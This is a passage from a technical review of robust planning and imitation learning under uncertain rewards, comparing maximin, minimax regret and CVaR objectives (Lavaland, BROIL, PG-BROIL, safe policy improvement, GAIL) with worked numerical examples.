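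A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called the environments toy problems and asked for a real-world task with a reward written by a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the written reward at random in the simple conditions and set it themselves in the harder ones, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of errors the model assumes. The outcome measure is also limited, because a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score.

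### Why the first attempt failed

Maximizing average return over the inferred rewards gives the same plan as using the average weights, so a robot that did this would ignore its uncertainty. If lava is no worse than grass on average under the prior, the robot may drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of weight vectors from the robot's belief and used absolute maximin over the sample.

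In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell said that this totally failed the first time and that it took him a long time to find out why. The sampled rewards had arbitrary offsets, which determined which reward counted as the worst more often than the rewards themselves did.

For example, a robot can wait where it is, follow a dirt path to the target, or take a shortcut over sand, which it has never seen. Its sample contains two rewards.

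| Route | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Path | −1 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 6 | −1 |

Absolute maximin picks Wait. If sampling gives A an offset of −10, the returns under A become −10, −11 and −4, and the robot takes the shortcut. If B has the offset instead, its returns become −10, −6 and −11, and the robot follows the path. The robot knows the same things about dirt and sand in all three cases. Milnor's axioms isolate this sensitivity to column shifts, and here a sampling algorithm produces the shifts by accident.

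How the designer codes the features can have the same effect. Suppose two actions have feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂, and the designer subtracts φ₂ from both. The second action then scores zero under every reward, and the first scores w · (φ₁ − φ₂), which is negative under any reward that favours the second. A worst-case planner will therefore choose the second action unless the first is better under every sampled weight vector. In the example, subtracting Path's features from both actions gives Shortcut returns of 7 and −5, so the robot prefers Path. Subtracting Shortcut's features instead gives Path returns of −7 and 5, so the robot prefers Shortcut.

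*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), suggests that offsets would cancel out if the inference were perfect. As the interviewer at AXRP pointed out, offsets can't change which action has the best average return even with ten samples, because each reward adds its own offset to every action. But a minimum depends on only one reward, so the offsets don't cancel, and a larger sample can only widen their range.

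### Three reference points

The remedy is to subtract a number cᵢ from all returns under the sampled weights wᵢ before taking the worst case:

$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\;\bigl[w_i\cdot\varphi(\xi)-c_i\bigr],$$

where ξ is a route and φ(ξ) its feature totals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways to choose cᵢ.

One possible reference point is the initial state, which is given a value of zero under every sampled reward. The robot then judges each route by how much better it is than staying put. When the rewards disagree strongly, the robot tries to stay where it is. This is a sensible default where stopping is safe, such as in a park, but a bad one where stopping is dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

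Another possible reference point is wᵢ · φ̃, the return that the written reward's behaviour earned in training. With this subtracted, the robot tries, when unsure, to reproduce the feature totals it would have had in training. This is demonstrator-relative maximin with the simulated training behaviour as the demonstrator, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis likens this default to the imitation method of Syed, Bowling and Schapire. The worst-case margin can be negative, unlike in Syed and Schapire's game, because the reference comes from another environment and the new environment may have no route with those totals.

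The last uses the logarithm of a normalizing constant:

$$c_i=\log\int_{\xi}\exp\bigl(w_i\cdot\varphi(\xi)\bigr)\,d\xi .$$

The difference wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ is then the log probability that a demonstrator takes route ξ, if they choose each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The robot picks the route whose lowest probability across the candidate rewards is highest, so its default is a compromise that isn't very unlikely under any of them.

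This third choice is close to minimax regret. If there are N possible routes, with a sum in place of the integral, then

$$\max_{\xi'} w_i\cdot\varphi(\xi')\;\le\;c_i\;\le\;\max_{\xi'} w_i\cdot\varphi(\xi')+\log N .$$

The score of a route is therefore its negative regret minus an amount between 0 and log N. The negative regret alone approximates the score well when returns differ by much more than log N. This condition can be hard to meet, since log N is about 28 for a robot that chooses among four moves at each of 20 steps.

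In the sand example, if Path has the same feature totals as the training behaviour, each reference point leads to a different choice.

| Route | Lowest score, initial state | Lowest score, training totals | Lowest score, log normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | **0** | −4 | −6.0 |
| Path | −1 | **0** | −7.0 |
| Shortcut | −1 | −5 | **−5.0** |

All three are unaffected by the offsets that distorted absolute maximin. But removing the offsets does not settle what the robot should do, because each way of removing them brings in its own default. Hadfield-Menell drew the same conclusion in the AXRP interview. If a robot is to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, someone has to specify that behaviour, because the robot can't work it out from rewards it doesn't know.

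Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three reference points in a pilot, and the training totals did best. They think this was because the training and test maps were so similar. Lava was new, but the robot could usually still find a route much like those available in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation, so the result is weak evidence for using training totals in general.

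### One worst reward per route or per step

The pilot also compared two ways of taking the worst case, and this made more difference than the reference point. The formula above picks one worst reward for the whole route. The alternative picks a new one at every step:

$$\max_{\xi}\;\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\varphi(s_t).$$

The per-step version is easier to compute because it is an ordinary planning problem in which every state has its lowest sampled reward. The per-route version is not an ordinary planning problem, but it can be solved with the linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire.

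Planning against the worst reward at each step is never less pessimistic than planning against the worst single reward for the whole route, and it can combine values that no one reward in the set contains. Suppose a route crosses one cell of sand and one of gravel. Reward A gives −4 for sand and 3 for gravel, and reward B gives the reverse. The route returns −1 under both rewards, but per-step planning counts both cells at −4 and values the route at −8. The robot would then prefer a familiar route with a return of −3, although that route is worse under both rewards.

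Yet the per-step version was substantially more robust in the pilot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample that stands in for the robot's full belief. Planning per route requires a single sampled reward that rates every unfamiliar terrain on the route as bad, while planning per step only requires each terrain to be rated bad by some sampled reward. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and each sampled reward has an independent 50% chance of rating any one of them as bad. With ten samples, there is a 99.5% chance that all five terrains are each rated bad by at least one reward, but only a 27% chance that any one reward rates all five as bad.

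So the extra pessimism made up for poor sampling. A robot with a complete description of its reward set wouldn't need that correction.

### Maximin over the rewards that fit a demonstrator

Huang, Wu and colleagues start from such a description in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018). They suggest that the per-step rule may be too pessimistic and let the adversary choose only one reward for the whole task. Their apprentice watches a demonstrator in one environment and then works in another, which may contain new terrain. The features and the true weights are the same in both.

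The reward set contains every weight vector w, with entries between −1 and 1, under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal:

$$w\cdot\mu_E\;\ge\;w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\quad\text{for all achievable totals }\mu .$$

Here "achievable" refers to the demonstrator's environment. When there are several demonstrators, each in its own environment, the apprentice intersects their reward sets and then applies absolute maximin in the new environment.

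The constraints are too numerous to list, but the apprentice can check any w by solving one planning problem, which is to find the best policy under w in the demonstrator's environment. If that policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε, w is not in the set, and the policy supplies an inequality that excludes it. Huang and colleagues show that the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in smaller and smaller ellipsoids, can use these checks to find the exact maximin policy in polynomial time.

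The ellipsoid method is slow in practice because one run needs many others inside it. The paper also gives an iterative algorithm, follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the apprentice sums the adversary's past weights, adds random noise and finds the best policy for the result. The adversary does the same with the apprentice's past feature totals and picks the worst weights in the set. The final policy is a random choice among the policies from all T rounds, and its worst-case return falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. MWAL would not work here because it would need a separate weight for each corner of the reward set, which can have exponentially many corners.

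The main experiment resembles Lavaland. The demonstrator worked on a 10-by-10 grid with a target worth 10 and equal shares of four terrain types, weighted −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. The apprentice then worked on a 50-by-50 grid where a fifth type, coloured red, covered 20% of the cells. The discount factor was 0.95 and ε was 0.5. The algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds, and the apprentice used the policies from the last 2,500. A baseline robot used the demonstrator's weights for the four known terrains and a random weight between −1 and 0 for red.

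Over 100 runs, the maximin apprentice never entered red terrain, while the baseline often did. On the other terrains, the apprentice divided its time much as the demonstrator had. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the apprentice kept further away from red cells. It still sometimes slipped onto them, but much less often than the baseline.

The experiment shows that the apprentice avoids unknown terrain, but it doesn't show that the apprentice should, since nothing in the demonstrations showed that red terrain was bad. Huang and colleagues also used only maps on which the target is reachable and worth reaching under every reward in the set. This excluded cases where caution would make the apprentice give up.

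### Where the zero comes from

Huang and colleagues subtract no reference point, so the zero of the reward must come from the bounds on the weights, the target's value of 10 and the coding of the features. The constraints on the reward set can't determine it in a task of fixed length, because they only compare one policy's return with another's.

The coding matters most for the red terrain. Its feature is 1 on red cells and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator's environment has no red cells, so the demonstrations don't constrain the feature's weight. The adversary can therefore set the weight to −1, which leads the apprentice to avoid red cells.

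The designer could instead have coded the feature as "not red", which is 1 on all other cells. In a task of fixed length, this feature adds the same amount to every policy's total in the demonstrator's environment, so its weight is again unconstrained. The adversary can set the weight to −1, penalizing every non-red cell. The same rule now sends the apprentice onto the red terrain, although both codings express the same preferences.

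Subtracting the demonstrator's totals from the apprentice's would remove the problem. Under either coding, the apprentice's margin over the demonstrator on this feature would be its time on red multiplied by a weight that could be positive or negative. The worst case is a loss proportional to that time, so the apprentice would avoid red under both codings. The original coding worked because it happened to assign zero to what the demonstrator did.

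Huang and colleagues use a two-route example to argue that their criterion is better than Syed and Schapire's. The top route returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and the bottom route returns 90 under both. The demonstrator takes the top route, and with ε = 25 both rewards fit this choice. Demonstrator-relative maximin chooses the top route, because the bottom one returns 10 less under the first reward. Absolute maximin chooses the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

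If the absolute returns are meaningful, the bottom route does look more robust. But adding 30 to every return under the second reward gives 100 and 100 for the top route and 90 and 120 for the bottom route, so absolute maximin now chooses the top. The shifted rewards fit the evidence just as well, because the demonstrator is still 20 short of the best return under the second reward. Minimax regret gives a firmer argument for leaving the demonstrator's route, since the largest regret is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom route, whatever the offset.

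### Avoiding good things

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows this. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step. They added a blue zone to the left, which subtracts 2 per step, and a yellow zone to the right, which adds 2 per step. The apprentice knew neither value. When it learned only from a demonstrator that had worked with just the blue zone present, it stayed in a narrow range between the two zones and missed the reward for entering the yellow one. Adding a demonstrator that had worked with the yellow zone ruled out the possible rewards that made yellow look dangerous, and the apprentice's range extended further to the right.

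In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell defends caution as a way to include knowledge that the robot's prior leaves out. The Lavaland prior was symmetric, so unknown terrain was as likely to be wonderful as terrible. He attributes that choice to laziness. In many real settings, some mistakes are catastrophic or lead to dead ends, while the gains from a lucky discovery are modest. A prior that reflected this would have a long tail only on the bad side, so even a robot maximizing its average return would avoid unknown terrain. Worst-case planning produces similar behaviour without anyone having to state how likely the disasters are.

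This argument is strongest when errors are irreversible, but irreversibility is also a reason to ask first. Suppose a robot makes the same trip on each of 100 days. Crossing the unknown terrain saves 1 per trip if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that the first crossing destroys the robot, a loss of 200. Crossing at once has an expected value of 90 − 20 = 70. Never crossing, as a worst-case planner that can't ask would choose, has a value of 0. Taking the long way round on the first day while waiting for a reliable answer has an expected value of 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. Asking is better than crossing at once whenever the chance of destruction is above about 0.5%.

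Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives a more general version of this argument. An action is worth θ to a person, and the robot doesn't know θ. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person approves exactly when θ is positive, proposing has an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta,0)]\;\ge\;\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta],\,0\bigr).$$

For example, if θ is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average and proposing is worth 5. The advantage can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the thesis's example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Answering also takes time and effort, so a robot that asks about every unfamiliar cell would be of little use.

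### Cautious planning with questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with badly specified rewards. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The robot moves around 12-by-12 grids and collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, it shows the designer a few possible reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in each environment. It updates its belief after every answer and plans cautiously in the meantime.

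An earlier method, whose questions all concerned a single environment, came close to optimal performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. Liampas's robot identified it after 6 questions about 5 environments each, or after a single question about 10 environments. Because the designer judges each environment separately, this took 30 answers in the first case and 10 in the second. When each new batch contained unfamiliar features, the robot needed about 40 answers.

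While the robot was still very unsure, the cautious routes had about half the variance in return of routes that maximized the average, but they also earned much less reward. This loss disappeared abruptly at about the point where the average-maximizing robot also became optimal. Caution therefore reduced reward only while the robot was uncertain, and the questions kept that period short.

Liampas also found that taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each step did worse, in both lost reward and variance, than subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. The worst-case rule becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows. On average, the worst of 10 samples lies at about the 9th percentile and the worst of 100 at about the 1st. A softer criterion such as CVaR lets the designer choose directly what fraction of the worst cases to consider.

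With a high enough variance penalty, the robot may choose an action that is certainly harmful over a good one with an uncertain reward. Using either the minimum or the variance penalty could also lead to what Liampas calls blindness to success, in which the robot stays in safe states near its starting point and ignores its goal. Neither formula subtracts a reference point, so arbitrary offsets can still influence the robot's choices through both the minimum and the variance.

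In these tests, a program that knew the true reward simulated the designer's answers. Liampas notes that a real designer does not know the true reward and would find it hard to judge a reward function from a list of weights. He suggests showing people the routes each candidate reward would produce, so that they can compare behaviour instead.

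## One ambiguous demonstration: robust return or robust margin

Brown and colleagues' Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) applies CVaR to a Bayesian posterior over rewards, so the apprentice guards against a group of bad cases, not only the single worst sample. BROIL can optimize either the apprentice's return or its margin over the demonstrator. Both versions use the same optimizer and the same sampled rewards, so any difference in behaviour comes from subtracting the demonstrator's return. On a small grid with one demonstration, the two versions produced different routes.

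### Averaging the worst cases

Suppose a policy has the following returns under ten equally likely rewards:

−8, −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10

The average is 3.5 and the lowest is −8. CVaR at the 80% level is the average of the worst 20%. Here those are −8 and −2, so CVaR is −5. A related measure, value at risk, is the highest level that the policy reaches with probability at least 80%, which is 1 here. If the −8 were −100, value at risk would still be 1, but CVaR would fall to −51.

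CVaR is also easier to optimize. Finding the policy with the highest value at risk is NP-hard, while CVaR leads to a linear program because it has an equivalent definition as a maximum:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Bigl(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma-X)^+\bigr]\Bigr).$$

In the example, α = 0.8 and the maximum is at σ = 1. Two returns are below 1, by 9 and 3, each with probability 0.1, so the formula gives 1 − (0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 3)/0.2 = −5.

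Considering only the tail can make an apprentice too cautious, like an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. BROIL therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the average and CVaR. Let ψᵢ be either the return or the margin under sampled reward i, which has probability pᵢ. The linear program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,\sigma,\,z}\quad & \lambda\sum_i p_i\,\psi_i(x)+(1-\lambda)\Bigl[\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Bigr]\\
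\text{subject to}\quad & z_i\ge \sigma-\psi_i(x),\quad z_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i,
\end{aligned}$$

where x is the policy's occupancy measure and satisfies the same constraints as in LPAL. With λ = 0 only the tail counts, and with λ = 1 only the average does. On a laptop, solving the program for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes.

Brown and colleagues first tried the absolute version on a problem with no demonstrator. A factory machine passes through four stages of wear, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. With λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always at the fourth.

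The demonstrator's average return over the posterior does not depend on the apprentice's policy, so subtracting it does not change which policy maximizes the average term. The two versions therefore choose the same policy when λ = 1. The reference point affects the choice of policy only through the tail term, where it changes which sampled rewards count as the bad cases.

### The red and white grid

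The grid has red cells, white cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The apprentice knows how its moves work but not the reward for each colour. It sees one demonstration, in which the demonstrator stays on white cells and leaves through the exit. The demonstrator never visits the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells.

Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and used CVaR at the 95% level, so the tail contains the worst 100 samples. They scaled each pair of colour weights to length 1, which leaves only the balance between the two colours uncertain.

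With λ = 0, the absolute version takes a shortcut through a red cell on the far right, while the margin version avoids red cells completely. As λ increases, the margin version crosses red cells more readily, and at λ = 1 it takes the shortcut too. The shortcut is therefore better under the average sampled reward, and only the margin version with enough weight on the tail avoids it.

A calculation with two rewards shows why. Suppose the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell, while the detour and the demonstrator's route, which starts elsewhere, each cross five white cells. Under the first reward, the penalty is 0.6 per white cell and 0.8 per red cell. Under the second, the penalties are 0.1 and 1. Without discounting, the results are as follows.

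| Route | Return if white is costly | Return if white is cheap | Lowest return | Lowest margin over the demonstrator | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2.0 | −1.2 | **−2.0** | −0.7 | **0.7** |
| Detour | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | **0** | 1.0 |

Every route crosses some white cells, so absolute return is lowest under the reward that penalizes white cells heavily. The shortcut crosses fewer of them than the detour, so its worst-case return is higher. But the heavy white penalty also lowers the demonstrator's return. The demonstrator's returns under the two rewards are −3.0 and −0.5, the same as the detour's, so the detour's margin is zero under both. The demonstrator crossed no red cells, so nothing in its return offsets the penalty for the shortcut's red cell, and the shortcut's margin is −0.7 when the white penalty is small.

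Minimax regret, which BROIL does not compute, also favours the shortcut in this example, but for a different reason. The shortcut gains 1.0 over the detour under one reward and loses 0.7 under the other. If the shortcut had one more white cell, it would gain 0.4 and lose 0.8, and minimax regret among unmixed routes would favour the detour. Absolute maximin would still pick the shortcut, since its worst-case return would be −2.6, compared with −3.0 for the detour.

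The cancellation also depends on the length of the demonstration, so a single demonstration is an unreliable reference point when the apprentice starts somewhere else. If the demonstrator had started closer to the exit and crossed only three white cells, the detour's lowest margin would be −1.2 and the shortcut's −0.9, so the margin version would also choose the shortcut.

The absolute version also chose a different action from the demonstrator's in one of the demonstrated states. Brown and colleagues attribute this to their model of the demonstrator, which allows for occasional mistakes. When they assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the absolute version matched every demonstrated action.

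### Feature matching on the same grid

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the choice of actions as random as possible. The two alternatives to BROIL produced erratic policies. LPAL always avoided red but often took a long time to reach the exit. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit.

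Matching causes LPAL's delays. Brown and colleagues did not assume that the apprentice knew whether each colour was good or bad, so they let LPAL's weights take either sign, which turns it into feature matching. An apprentice that starts near the exit must then spend extra time on white cells to match the demonstrator's total.

The comparison therefore uses a version of LPAL without the prior information it was designed to use. If the designer had specified that both colours had negative rewards, any policy that avoided red and spent no more time on white than the demonstrator would have been a solution, including one that left quickly. BROIL inferred from the demonstration that leaving was probably good. The modified LPAL could not do this because its reward set does not depend on how well each reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

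### Judging a policy by its own posterior

To avoid choosing one true reward, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same 2,000 samples that BROIL had used for planning. Both versions of BROIL clearly beat LPAL and the maximum-entropy policy on this test, but that result was almost guaranteed because, with λ = 0, BROIL finds the policy with the highest possible CVaR over those samples. For the same reason, the absolute version must do at least as well as the margin version on the CVaR of return, and the margin version must do at least as well on the CVaR of the margin. The test shows how the objectives differ, but it doesn't show which route would be better for the demonstrator.

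*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. Its experiment uses 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five short demonstrations each. For each grid, one policy maximizes average return over the posterior and another maximizes CVaR over the worst 10%. The table gives results for a slow sampling method that represents the posterior accurately. Returns are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

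| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior | CVaR over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Highest CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The truly optimal policy has by far the worst posterior scores of the three. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy often enters cells that are risky under the posterior. A low posterior score therefore means that the demonstrations give little reason to trust a policy, not that the policy is bad.

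Optimizing CVaR made almost no difference to true return in this experiment, since the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points. With the faster approximate posterior that Bajgar and colleagues propose, it reduced true return from 70.8 to 66.9. It helped a great deal with an older approximation whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. With that approximation, the policy for the average reward scored −22.2, which is worse than random, while the CVaR policy scored 36.7. Optimizing CVaR was thus most useful when the posterior was wrong, but even then the return was far below what a better posterior achieved. All these policies optimize absolute return, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to optimize return or margin.

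*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines "Bayesian risk regret" as the shortfall from the action with the highest CVaR under the current posterior, rather than from the best action under the true reward, so an apprentice can have no regret in this sense and still be far from optimal under the true reward.

### Learning by trial and error

BROIL's linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, adjusts a neural network policy in small steps:

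1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward.
3. Find the cutoff σ that separates the worst cases from the rest.
4. Change the policy in the direction that improves its returns, giving extra weight to the rewards at or below the cutoff.

The extra weight comes from BROIL's objective, which multiplies the probability of a reward above the cutoff by λ and the probability of a reward at or below it by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α). With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, these factors are 0.8 and 4.8, so a reward in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable reward above the cutoff. The apprentice needs no additional runs because it can score one run under any number of rewards.

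In one test, a robot had to reach a goal and could cut through a grey region. Crossing it was good on average but had a 5% chance of a very large penalty. The robot went straight through when λ was high and almost entirely avoided it when λ was low. Training became unstable near λ = 0. The resulting policy had worse average return and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2, so the algorithm had failed to find the best policy for its objective.

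Three further experiments used demonstrations and measured success on the task itself. In the first, a robot had to collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It learned from a person's preferences within three pairs of demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A policy trained on the average reward from the same kind of posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps in the border. None of the other methods collected more than 3.4 pieces. Javed and colleagues report results for the best of several values of λ, which favours their method somewhat, but the difference is large.

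They explain that many sampled rewards gave white a negative weight, so the robot could not do well under all of them just by staying in the white area. A reward offset may also have contributed. The posterior had only 20 samples, so CVaR at the 95% level is the lowest return across those samples. If the white and grey areas cover the whole map, the steps spent in them add up to 100 in every 100-step episode. Each sample then offsets every policy's return by 100 times its white weight, apart from a correction for time spent in grey. The robot picks up fewer than ten pieces of trash, so this offset largely determines which sample is the worst case.

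In one set of 20 samples, the white and trash weights had a correlation of −0.46, so rewards with a low white weight tended to value trash more. The offset would have directed training towards rewards that favour collecting trash. This suited the task, but a different correlation could have had the opposite effect. Subtracting the return of demonstrations of the same length would have removed the offset.

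The second experiment used a robot arm and a region that no demonstration had entered. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for a policy trained on the average reward. It spent 102 steps at the target, compared with 94.5, but the results varied so widely between episodes that this second difference is not convincing. In the third experiment, an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL's average score was 23.9, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

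### Imitate where unsure, improve where confident

Javed and colleagues used absolute return in these experiments, but they also derived a version for the margin. With linear rewards, the margin under sampled weights wᵢ is

$$V(\pi,r_i)-V(\pi_E,r_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\bigl[\mu_j(\pi)-\mu_{E,j}\bigr].$$

If the apprentice matches the demonstrator on feature j, the bracket is zero and uncertainty about that feature's weight creates no risk. If the apprentice is confident that a feature is good, it can gain by collecting more of that feature. Javed and colleagues conclude that the apprentice can imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and improve on the demonstrator where it is known.

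Suppose every sampled reward gives a piece of trash a value of 1, but a step on a carpet may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The demonstrator takes four steps on the carpet. An apprentice that also takes four and collects three more pieces of trash has a margin of 3 under every reward. If it takes two or six steps instead, its worst-case margin falls to 1. An apprentice maximizing worst-case absolute return would avoid the carpet unless crossing it brought in enough trash, because each step there is worth −1 in the worst case.

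In Syed and Schapire's game, the carpet's unknown sign would have ruled out a guaranteed improvement. Here one is possible because every sample also assigns positive value to trash, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the posterior. If every sample does so only because the model of the demonstrator is wrong, the apprentice will abandon good behaviour for a policy that the samples wrongly rate as better.

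### Safe improvement over an existing policy

Companies face a similar problem when they use limited data to replace a working strategy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study it with known rewards and a set of possible transition probabilities. They maximize the worst-case margin over the current policy, which they call the baseline. The company can always keep the baseline, so the best worst-case margin is never negative. If the true transition probabilities are in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

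Their example shows why a safety test should evaluate both policies under the same uncertainty. The baseline makes a small mistake at the start, where the outcome is certain, then acts optimally where the outcome is uncertain, and returns either −10 or 10. The improved policy corrects the mistake and returns −9 or 11. It is better by 1 in both cases, but a common safety test compares its lowest return with the baseline's highest. The test rejects the improved policy because −9 is less than 10, and it would also reject the baseline compared with itself because −10 is less than 10.

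Petrik and colleagues also prove that if the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, maximizing the worst-case margin is the same as maximizing the worst-case return. The baseline's return is then a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is chosen. Likewise, when rewards are uncertain, subtracting the demonstrator's return can change the choice only if that return varies across the candidate rewards, as it does in the grid with high-penalty and low-penalty white cells.

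In another grid from Bajgar and colleagues, the apprentice knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one on the shortest route to the goal. A policy for the average reward crosses the unknown tile. A cautious policy, which subtracts two standard deviations from the average, goes around it even though it uses absolute return. The return of any route that avoids the tile barely changes from one candidate reward to another, so subtracting that return would make almost no difference. By contrast, Brown and colleagues' absolute version crossed red because the familiar white cells were uncertain too.

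BROIL needs only a linear program because a policy's occupancy measure does not depend on the reward, so the policy's return is linear in quantities that the optimizer controls. Uncertain transitions, however, make the worst-case margin NP-hard to optimize, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exact. In a simulated customer-service problem, this approximation improved on the baseline even with little data by keeping the baseline's actions where the model was poor. Trusting the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the baseline.

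BROIL's margin version offers a weaker, probabilistic form of this guarantee. Suppose λ = 0, α = 0.95, and the apprentice could reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals. Copying the demonstrator has a CVaR of zero, so the best policy's CVaR is at least zero. Value at risk is never lower than CVaR, so the apprentice does at least as well as the demonstrator with a posterior probability of at least 95%. With a positive λ, this guarantee no longer holds, because a high average can compensate for a negative CVaR.

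### When one demonstration is not enough

An apprentice that can ask for more demonstrations needs to know when to stop. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures regret under each sampled reward as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

$$\frac{V^*(r)-V(\pi,r)}{V^*(r)-V(\pi_{\text{rand}},r)}.$$

The robot stops asking when a high percentile of this quantity over the posterior is below a threshold the user chooses. A constant added to the reward cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and the reward's scale cancels between them, whereas ordinary regret still depends on the scale. A user can therefore set the threshold as a percentage without knowing the units of the reward. The random policy is the second reference point, so the percentage also depends on how badly random behaviour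 does in the task.

The next demonstration should also be informative. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requests further demonstrations from the states likely to reveal the most about the apprentice's regret. In a simulated lunar lander, Bajgar and colleagues found that a related rule, which targets the risk of high regret, substantially outperformed random requests. So did a rule that selects demonstrations for information about the reward itself.

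## Minimax regret in deep imitation learning

BROIL guards against a finite list of sampled rewards. When a neural network represents the reward, the possible rewards are too varied to list, and the apprentice can't compute the best policy for each. Deep imitation learning therefore trains the policy and the reward against each other in small steps. Its best-known method is a form of demonstrator-relative maximin, and a more recent method minimizes the largest regret instead.

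### Imitation as a game against a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method, GAIL, belongs to a family of games that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes out in terms of costs. With rewards as negative costs, the apprentice solves

$$\max_{\pi}\Bigl\{H(\pi)+\min_{r}\bigl[V(\pi,r)-V(\pi_E,r)+\psi(r)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

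H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and ψ(r) is a penalty that discourages the adversary from choosing certain rewards. The rest of the inner bracket is the margin over the demonstrator. The objective becomes Syed and Schapire's game if we drop the entropy term and set ψ to zero inside their reward set and infinity outside it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same link to earlier apprenticeship learning.

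If ψ is constant, every reward is allowed. The apprentice must then take each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Ho and Ermon point out that this is intractable in large environments, while the versions with linear rewards are tractable but can't match the demonstrator exactly without careful tuning. They chose a penalty that turns the adversary into a classifier, D, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out, the classifier maximizes

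$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\log D(s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)\bigr],$$

and the apprentice tries to make this maximum as small as possible, so its reward for a step is −log(1 − D).

Suppose one action in a given state accounts for 30% of the demonstrator's steps and 10% of the apprentice's. The best classifier gives it a D of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which earns the apprentice a reward of 1.39. If both take the action equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the apprentice takes it three times as often as the demonstrator, the reward falls to 0.29. Once the apprentice matches the demonstrator everywhere, the reward is 0.69 everywhere and no longer contains information about the task.

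The apprentice therefore has no incentive to improve on the demonstrator, as in Syed and Schapire's game when the designer knows none of the signs.

### Keeping every reward that nearly fits

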